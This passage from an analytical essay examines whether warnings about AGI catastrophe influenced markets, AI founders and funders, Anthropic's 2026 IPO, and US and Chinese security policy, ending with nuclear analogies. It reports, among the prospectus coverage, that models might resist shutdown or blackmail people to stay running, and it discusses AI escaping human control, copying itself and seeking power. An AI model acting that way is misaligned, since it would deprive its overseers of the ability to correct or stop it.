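A steady share price after a warning could therefore mean that investors ignored it, or that they believed what it said about both AGI's danger and its power, and the two effects on the price cancelled out. Faster growth also might not raise share prices because, as Chow and colleagues point out, it would raise interest rates too, making distant profits worth less today. They therefore prefer interest rates as a gauge of investors' beliefs, although Maresca's model gives reason to doubt that gauge too.

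### Why a believer might not trade

Prices may also fail to reflect some investors' sincere fear of extinction. No one can insure against extinction, because no one would be left to pay or collect the claim. An investor who expects extinction could borrow a large sum for 30 years and spend it now, but few lenders would offer such a loan without collateral, and she would be ruined if she was wrong. Many of the largest holders of government bonds, such as pension funds and central banks, must also meet obligations or follow rules, whatever their managers think about AI.

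A professional trader who fears an AGI catastrophe could bet that long-term interest rates will rise, by selling borrowed bonds and buying them back once they are cheaper. But the bet pays off only if other investors become frightened early enough for her to spend the profit. If they stay calm until the catastrophe, she loses money every year that rates stay low and never makes it back. She may therefore be quite sure of the danger and still not make the trade, because her profit depends on when other investors become afraid.

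## What founders and funders did after hearing the warnings

Founders and their early backers often give reasons for their decisions in emails, interviews and court papers, so it is sometimes possible to check whether a warning influenced them. This is harder with bond prices, which combine the views of many people who don't have to explain themselves. The evidence is strongest when someone cited the danger at the time and had no obvious other reason to act.

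### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg already took the danger seriously, and in 2011 he told an interviewer for the online forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. Few investors wanted to hear about AGI. Hassabis has said he was looking for a rich contrarian and settled on Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel backed the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by Yudkowsky's organisation, so Hassabis and Legg arranged to speak there. Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess at a party at Thiel's house, and Thiel invited the two men back to pitch their company, then invested.

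People who worried about superintelligence had brought DeepMind together with Thiel, its first big investor, but that doesn't mean Thiel invested out of worry. Elon Musk, another early investor, told CNBC in June 2014 that he had put money into DeepMind to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology, not to make a return. By then Google had bought the company for ordinary commercial reasons and with far more money.

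The evidence is better for OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and several others founded that December. Altman accepted the danger and treated it as a reason to compete, though with a company rather than a country. He was also trying to recruit Musk, who was known to fear AI, so he had a reason to write in those terms whatever his other motives.

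In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was a founder of OpenAI, so his account of that decision is good evidence, and his email supports it. His claim about DeepMind's funding is weaker evidence, and he was teasing a critic who thinks OpenAI should not exist. The remark also doesn't address what would have happened without Yudkowsky. After neural networks made a leap in image recognition in 2012, large technology companies competed to hire the researchers behind it, and they would have done so without warnings about extinction. The warnings probably affected who founded the leading laboratories, and perhaps when, more than whether anyone would try to build AGI.

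Anthropic's founders repeated the pattern in 2021, when they left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. In an interview with Channel 4 News, Geoffrey Hinton described their dilemma as a choice between working for the company that worries most about safety, in the hope that it reaches AGI first, and trying to slow everyone down. He said he would choose the second.

### Funding without a product

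Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote with a colleague in July 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. A year later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more the following spring, at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

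Safe Superintelligence had no revenue, so its investors must have thought that superintelligence was possible and that Sutskever, one of the most distinguished researchers in the field, might build it. It is less clear that talk of danger helped him raise the money, since a famous researcher could evidently raise billions without it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, before it had released a product, and she didn't build her pitch around extinction.

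Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Sutskever's safety team at OpenAI, came closer to turning his warning into an investment strategy. His essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence could follow quickly, and that humans might fail to control it. He gave the same name to an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal.

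When the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner's biography on its website already named the fund's main backers, including Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. Those backers may have heard his argument privately, but its publication can't have persuaded them. It may well have drawn later investors. They could work out what to buy from the forecast of AI's power, because AGI would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, but the chapter on losing control suggested no comparable trade.

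### What Anthropic told its buyers

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, is a much larger case. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US regulator, so the September warnings did not prompt the listing. It published its prospectus on 26 October.

American companies' filings for investors must include a section called risk factors, which lists whatever could harm the investment. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's risk factors took up 93 of its filing's 335 pages, while those of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, took up 38 of more than 250. Anthropic wrote that without enough safeguards, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing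 lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company warned that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation.

Critics thought the warning in Anthropic's IPO filing was weaker than its length suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi observed that Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated the problem of making AI do what people intend as mostly routine. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing contained little information for people other than investors about the risks to them.

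That is partly because risk factors concern the investment, so Anthropic had to describe each danger as a danger to its business. For example, if its models improved faster than its safety measures, it could face safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly tells investors that AI's dangers can show up as legal liability, higher security costs or slower releases. Investors can price all of these risks without considering the end of humanity.

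The prospectus also tied the investment opportunity to the danger. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's central plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet the prospectus warned that models built this way could inherit hard-to-detect flaws and could arrive faster than the company could test them.

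### The sale

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, raising $81.3 billion. It had planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78, as Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. Trading began the next day.

| When | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer |
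|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | about $88.30 | +6% |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | +6% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |

Reports of Anthropic's first day of trading differ because they measure from different prices. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*, investors who bought at the offer price were up 17% by the close, while those who bought in the first trade were down nearly 13%.

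Investors ordered almost seven times the number of shares available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. That probably overstates demand, since investors who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more than they want. Some of the demand was also automatic, because index funds buy whatever their index contains. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* cites an estimate that these funds would take about 28% of the shares on offer. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares in a separate placement. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so they had business reasons to want it well funded.

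The later fall is also a poor measure of fear. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, shows that Nvidia lost 47.5% and the S&P 500 lost 11.6% between 6 October and 20 November. The decline therefore began well before Anthropic listed, and even before it published the prospectus. On 20 November Anthropic's shares fell 9.1%, but Nvidia's fell 13.8%. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*, attributes that day's losses to doubts about the trillions of dollars going into data centres and to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff* also cites inflation, a near-certain rise in interest rates, and fears over "risks associated with artificial intelligence", which it does not specify.

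Anthropic's shares missed the rally that followed Huang's reinstatement on 23 November and fell below their offer price the next day. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. Analysts in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* pointed to a high valuation, and the article listed cheaper rival models and insider sales among the risks. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had each sold about $280 million of shares. Founders might sell because they fear catastrophe or simply because most of their wealth is in one company.

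### Why investors bought

Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November, a period that includes the September warnings. The simplest explanation is revenue, which was growing fast enough to account for the rise without the warnings. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

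Brokers who recommended the shares also based their case on growth. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* summarises favourable ratings from Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, which cited Anthropic's leading models, its business customers and the size of its market. Canaccord expected AI to move from helping employees to completing the work itself, which would let Anthropic compete for money that firms now spend on labour. Workers who tell pollsters they fear for their jobs are making much the same forecast. Investors who follow Canaccord's reasoning have accepted that AI will be powerful, but they could have learned this from Anthropic's sales figures rather than from warnings.

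Some buyers may have treated the risk factors as legal boilerplate. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) gives the length of Anthropic's section as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, so length alone shows little. But David Hsu of the Wharton School called the content "not an ordinary technology risk". Anthropic also mentioned risks where the law did not require it to. In the company's video for prospective investors, Amodei spoke of an "age of miracles" and of the need to manage the technology's risks, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports. On the day of the listing, he again mentioned "very real risks".

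Others may have heard the warning as proof of AI's power, as people who suspect the industry of marketing would expect. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and Boston 25 News describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and a fellow at MIT, told Channel 4 News that the sale felt like "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before something worse happened. The buyers he describes are both frightened and greedy, but this was his impression of other people, and the brokers' arguments don't rely on it.

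Investors can also believe the warning completely and still buy shares, since extinction would make every investment equally worthless. A column in The Business Times, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, calls this "both perverse and sensible".

This reasoning works only for extinction. If a disaster killed many people but left courts and stock markets open, Anthropic's shareholders could lose everything while owners of other companies lost much less. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. So an investor who took the prospectus seriously would have good reason to worry about catastrophes short of extinction, and to want a lower price or more control in return.

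Buyers of Anthropic's shares got little control. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many ordinary shares the public owns. A separate trust elects most of the board, but thezvi thinks the trust's purpose is good governance rather than AI safety. According to thezvi, Anthropic also made clear that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

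They did accept one legal constraint. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that this constraint might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The shares sold above the planned range, which gives no sign of such a discount, but there was no otherwise identical company without the constraint to compare Anthropic with.

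### Doubters, and OpenAI's delay

Many of the investors who stayed away were worried about money. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the opening valuation was "too rich for our tastes". Fisher Investments founder Ken Fisher advised people to think twice because a better time to buy often comes long after a company lists. Investors could hold either objection whatever they believed about AGI.

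Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road counted the warnings against Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* covered a draft that leaked before the public filing. In it, Noren said that the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow, and that retail investors had every reason to doubt that it could. He took the danger seriously enough to question the investment, but his concern was Anthropic's growth, and he did not argue for restraining AI.

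OpenAI may be the clearest case of a warning delaying fundraising. It had also filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but the Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had signalled it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting. That same week, the company held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations. It has since postponed the offering until 2027, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*.

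Besides safety, Altman may have had financial reasons for waiting. Noren thought concern about AI's path to profit had grown significantly since June, and analysts told Weinberg that Anthropic's sale could make it harder for OpenAI to go public. But Altman gave his signal weeks before the November rout, so the rout can't have been his original reason.

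## What national-security documents and officials say about AGI

Governments, like founders, often publish the reasoning they are willing to defend in public. Their strategies and speeches show whether they treat AGI as a reason to race or to hold back. These sources are less useful for learning what officials privately believe. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, for example, has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of the technology. They also cannot show that a warning caused a policy, since an official who cites China after hearing a warning about extinction may have been citing China for years.

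The most vivid language about AGI comes mainly from people who can't commit a government to anything. Serving officials can, but advisory commissions can only recommend, and former officials and think-tank analysts speak for themselves.

### A race that began before the warnings

The term AGI has military roots. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, cites a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security. The definition covered systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

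American officials were also hearing about an AI race with China well before the extinction statement of 2023. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced NSCAI's final report in 2021, said that America "must win the AI competition" with China. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the report, urged the government to organise itself to win it.

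Schmidt and Work described dangers from misuse and did not mention loss of control. They expected states, criminals and terrorists to launch AI-powered cyberattacks, and feared that AI would be a weapon of first resort in future wars. They proposed more AI as the remedy because they thought the country could not defend itself without it, and they asked for $40 billion for research as a down payment.

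AGI was only a small part of NSCAI's work. In a draft from January 2021, NSCAI judged that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but still wanted the United States to work towards more human-like systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, part of the final report, kept a section on AGI. NSCAI also favoured some restraint, calling for a ban on nuclear launches triggered by AI, according to ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*, and for regular high-level talks with China on emerging technology, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

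The warnings of 2023 therefore can't have created the idea of a race, but they may have strengthened it or persuaded some officials that the race was to build AGI.

### Biden's memorandum

Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024, more than a year after the heads of the leading laboratories had warned of extinction. Neither its statement of policy nor its three objectives mentions AGI, extinction or loss of control. Biden warned that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors if the government didn't act "with responsible speed". He also warned of misuse, and that AI systems without enough protections could cause harm even without malicious intent.

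His detailed orders come closer to the catastrophe warnings. He gave the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to begin testing at least two of the most advanced models before their release, if companies agreed. The tests would cover whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. They would also cover whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. An AI system that escaped human control would probably need both abilities.

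The White House thus wanted to measure something close to loss of control, but did not yet consider it a reason to limit development. In the same memorandum, Biden told officials to speed up permits for AI infrastructure and help bring foreign experts to the United States. He justified safety testing partly as a way to preserve American leadership.

Commentators could make the memorandum sound more focused on one goal than it was. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took it mainly as a sign that the administration understood the threat of losing the global AI race. Someone more worried about controlling AI could have quoted the memorandum's testing orders and drawn a different lesson.

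### Safety becomes security

In February 2025 two analysts at RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, put rivalry, misuse and loss of control on a single list. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd named five problems that AGI could pose for national security:

- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive advantage
- a slower shift in economic and military power between countries
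- weapons of mass destruction within reach of people with no expertise
- AI systems that act on their own, beyond human control
- instability as countries race towards AGI or fear that a rival is about to get it.

Mitre presented the list to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 25 March. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. In a later talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he stressed that progress on one problem could worsen another. For instance, a country that hurries to get a wonder weapon first has less time to make sure it can control what it builds.

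News coverage can lose that balance. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story on the hearing with the wonder weapons and quoted Mitre on AGI's "significant first-mover advantage". An official who read only those lines would have seen an argument for developing AGI quickly.

That same February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or free speech. Ministers presented its work as mainly about misuse, but the institute went on studying loss of control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

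Serving officials wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025. The plan treated AI primarily as a race for global dominance and called for removing regulations that slowed American companies. It also said that even experts often can't explain why a model produces a particular answer. It recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, because the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. The plan also called for the government to test advanced models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making weapons, but it did not present loss of control as a reason to slow down.

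Vice President JD Vance came closer to answering a catastrophe warning directly in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times. He said he had read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns that AI could wipe out humanity. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance did not dismiss the danger. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. One interview can't show how common this reasoning is among officials, or whether reading Kokotajlo made Vance more worried about China.

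### Gladstone AI's change of remedy

One of the starkest warnings in these documents comes from a report that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small firm founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. In March 2024 the firm warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", according to OODA Loop, citing TIME magazine. Among other measures, the firm proposed making it illegal to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. The department did not endorse the report.

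Thirteen months later, Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, explained how the American government could build superintelligence with the companies or take over the work. They had interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and researchers at the leading laboratories. The right project, they wrote, could give the United States a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage" over its adversaries. But until the leading American laboratories were secure, they wrote, there was "no lead for us to lose". They thought China had almost certainly penetrated all of them, so it might benefit from an American breakthrough before the United States did.

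The brothers still feared loss of control. They spoke with 12 current or former researchers at the laboratories and reported that typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ran from 10% to 80%. Researchers with a financial stake in a laboratory gave much the same answers as those without one. The brothers took this as evidence that the fear is not a ploy to get favourable regulation, though 12 people are too few to be sure.

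They wanted the project to take the danger seriously. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would each have to approve any training run likely to produce new weapons. A full-time expert would assess the risk of losing control and report directly to the head of the project. The government would also pay for much of the research on controlling superintelligence, because companies have little commercial reason to do it.

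But they no longer concluded that the danger called for limiting development. They now treated loss of control largely as a defect that could ruin a weapon, since a system for disabling an adversary's capabilities would be "useless if it behaves unpredictably". They acknowledged that control might be impossible but were optimistic that the problem could be solved well enough, and they wrote that America could not let fear of failure hold it back in a race with China. Altman had reasoned similarly about Google in his 2015 email to Musk.

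The Harris brothers' plan is a problem for Karnofsky's advice to warn people that AI could turn on whoever builds it. They understood that danger well and explained it at length, yet still planned for a race.

However, their two reports do not show that fear turned into rivalry. The first investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, already covered the theft of models by foreign states. The second report, published after Trump replaced Biden, addressed a different question, how a national project could succeed if the government launched one. The authors also saw some value in restraint, and wanted chips that could verify compliance with an international agreement, which would give the two countries a way to reduce tensions.

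### Beall's two races

Mark Beall, who worked on AI at the Pentagon during Trump's first term, thinks that officials confuse two races. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech to researchers and officials in Washington, Beall (2025) described the first as the familiar contest with China for economic and military supremacy, and the second as humanity's race to prepare for superintelligence before it arrives. He wanted America to dominate the first "without triggering disaster in the second".

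For the first race, he proposed stricter export controls, faster military use of AI and more sales of American systems abroad. He also wanted plans to deter attacks on data centres and leading researchers, because a country that feared falling permanently behind might strike before its rival reached AGI.

For the second, Beall called for a huge increase in alignment research, secret government tests for loss of control, and a "grand bargain" with China. He argued that an AGI race with China can't be won, "only survived", because no country yet knows how to steer such systems reliably. He favoured a treaty and said that Trump might be uniquely placed to negotiate it. If AGI threatened the constitutional order, he would consider nationalising its development.

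Both races use the same chips, data centres and researchers, so a country that builds better AI to outdo China commercially also moves closer to superintelligence. China may not believe that its rival will stop short. Beall proposed combining deterrence with diplomacy, but he did not say how far a country could compete in the first race without losing the second.

He also thought that some people concerned about AGI had done harm by avoiding talking to Washington. They feared, he said, that drawing officials' attention to AGI would speed up the race. As a result of their silence, many officials were unaware that AGI might arrive soon or discounted the possibility. His account conflicts with the idea that the warnings of 2023 had set off a race for AGI in Washington by the middle of 2025. But he was urging technologists to engage with the government, so he had reason to stress how little officials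 knew.

### Is AGI a prize worth racing for?

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked six specialists how a race for AGI could affect international security. The specialists disagreed about where the danger lies (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*).

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, thought the danger came from speed, because competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. He expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and to make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, was more worried about a long period in which nobody could tell how close a rival was to AGI. She thought a faster and more open race might be safer because countries would misjudge one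 another less. Both were warning of danger, but someone who knew only that Kreps favoured speed could think she was promoting rivalry.

James Fearon doubted that the winner of a race to AGI would gain as much as many people suppose. To attack a nuclear power safely, a country would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once or stop every missile fired in reply. Fearon argued that even AGI could not make either plan reliable, because nobody could test it under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. He was more concerned that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

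Karl Mueller pointed out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain the power to disarm it may attack the rival's AI facilities, even if Fearon is right that this power is a fantasy. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm too. By Mueller's reasoning, a warning that exaggerates what AGI could do for its owner may be dangerous even if no one builds AGI.

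These papers show that some security specialists see AGI as dangerous, but not how many do. RAND's programme on AGI takes money from donors who have long funded work on AI catastrophe, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to found. RAND says that donors don't influence its findings, but their money may still affect how many security specialists write about AGI. In Canada, the workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* similarly concluded that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

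### How Chinese officials read the danger

Chinese official texts also address both the dangers of AI and the competition over it. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on developers to keep AI under human control. It also opposed technological monopolies and attempts to obstruct other countries' development of AI, a clear reference to American export controls. American officials who warn about AI and then restrict chip sales may seem to Chinese officials to be protecting America's lead.

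A Chinese cybersecurity standards committee came closer to the catastrophe warnings in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, where it listed the risk that future systems could acquire resources, copy themselves, seek power and compete with humans for control. It listed many other risks too, including biased data and leaks of personal information, so the list doesn't show that China's leadership gave this one priority.

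At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In the same speech, he told officials to master core technologies such as advanced chips and become self-reliant. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, had told the World Economic Forum in January that nobody can accelerate with confidence without control of the brakes. Ding's speech and Trump's plan both present control as a way to go faster.

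Translation makes Chinese texts harder to compare with American ones. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator may have to choose between them. Britain considered the two terms different enough to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. When Chinese officials ask for "controllable" AI, they may also mean systems that do not produce politically forbidden material.

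Some Chinese scientists have endorsed the extinction warning. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement and that July told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. He spoke as a researcher and could not commit his government.

### Talking to a rival

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limited both countries in only one use of AI and left them free to build AGI.

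Some analysts wanted the United States and China to discuss AGI more directly. In *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, Chase and Marcellino (2025) applied RAND's five problems to the relationship. They suggested expert working groups, gradual steps to build confidence, and "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials meet with people outside government.

American interest in guardrail talks with China grew in 2026, after Anthropic developed its Claude Mythos model. The timing suggests that a working system may influence officials more than a forecast does, much as the attack on Hugging Face influenced Engagious's focus groups. It doesn't show which danger the officials had in mind. Two rivals can agree to keep hacking tools away from criminals while each tries to build better AI than the other. An agreement to prevent loss of control might require both to stop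 at the same point, and each would need to know that the other had stopped.

In the last of the RAND and Perry World House papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why that would be difficult. Military and civilian AI often look identical, so inspectors checking for violations would have to see many of a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, to tell military systems from civilian ones. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from profitable markets. The plan would make military AI easier to recognise but would not by itself stop anyone from building a superintelligence in a civilian laboratory.

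## Manhattan Project and other nuclear comparisons

American officials and their critics often compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Nuclear history offers at least three lessons: build the weapon before an enemy does, deter rivals from using it, or put it under international control. Events after 1939 lend some support to each, so people who agree that AGI resembles the bomb can still disagree about what to do.

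### From a warning to a weapon

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, feared that Hitler's scientists would use newly discovered uranium fission to make a bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. They warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

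Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with $6,000 for experiments. The United States committed to building a bomb only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that one was feasible. The army's programme, the Manhattan Project, began in 1942. The letter therefore helped to start the programme but was not enough on its own.

The German army gave up on building a bomb in 1942, and by the end of 1944 American investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned there was no German bomb to fear, but almost nobody followed him. In July 1945 Szilard petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

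### The scientists' campaign for control

After Hiroshima, many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned for international control of atomic energy. They founded the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lobbied Congress, and described in lectures and magazines what a bomb would do to an American city. They had some success at home, where Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission instead of the army in 1946.

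International control failed. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous facilities. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties no government could veto, and America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

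The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' appeals to fear helped defeat their own aims. The scientists expected frightened people to accept international control. When the negotiations failed, Americans were still frightened and now had an enemy to fear, so staying ahead in bombs seemed the natural way to protect themselves. Karnofsky worried that warnings about AI would have a similar effect.

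Boyer's argument is plausible about American opinion, but the scientists' campaign can't have caused the arms race. Stalin ordered a crash programme within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, before the campaign had properly begun. Most Americans also told pollsters in 1945 that their country should keep the bomb's secret. Another historian, Lawrence Wittner, gave public fear more credit. He argued in *The Struggle Against the Bomb* that protest helped restrain governments and push them towards treaties. For example, alarm about radioactive fallout preceded the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. By then the American and Soviet governments had a limited agreement that both could accept, which they had lacked in 1946.

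### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) applied the first lesson to AGI in November 2024. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how economic ties with China affect national security. The first of ten key recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which moves an order ahead of other customers'. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them supported this one.

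The commissioners' evidence does not show that America was about to lose such a race. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, calls the two countries "neck-and-neck" across several critical technologies, but on AI it puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models. It cites estimates that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips and at least a year or two behind in AI itself. The commissioners based their case for urgency more on China's ambitions and spending, and on the advantages they expected the first country to succeed would gain.

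The journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending the race. None supported commissioner Jacob Helberg's claim to Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely noted that China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set ordinary industrial growth targets. He also found basic errors, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a definition that required AGI to be both "as good as" people and better than the best of them.

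Lovely compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The lack of evidence is a serious fault in such an expensive and dangerous proposal. But as Lovely acknowledged, that lack doesn't prove that China wasn't racing, and an industrial plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

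Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the project to his colleagues, told Axios he thought everyone was heading towards AGI and America had to get there first. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. On that assumption, the lack of evidence that China is racing is no reason to wait. Szilard had reasoned in much the same way about Germany and had overestimated it, though his reasoning was more excusable because war was approaching.

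Axios also asked Kuiken how he had factored in the danger of humans losing control of AGI. He replied that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and added that there would be risks to confront along the way. His preference for American democracy is relevant to who should own AGI, but not to whether its owner could control it.

### Wright's second Manhattan Project

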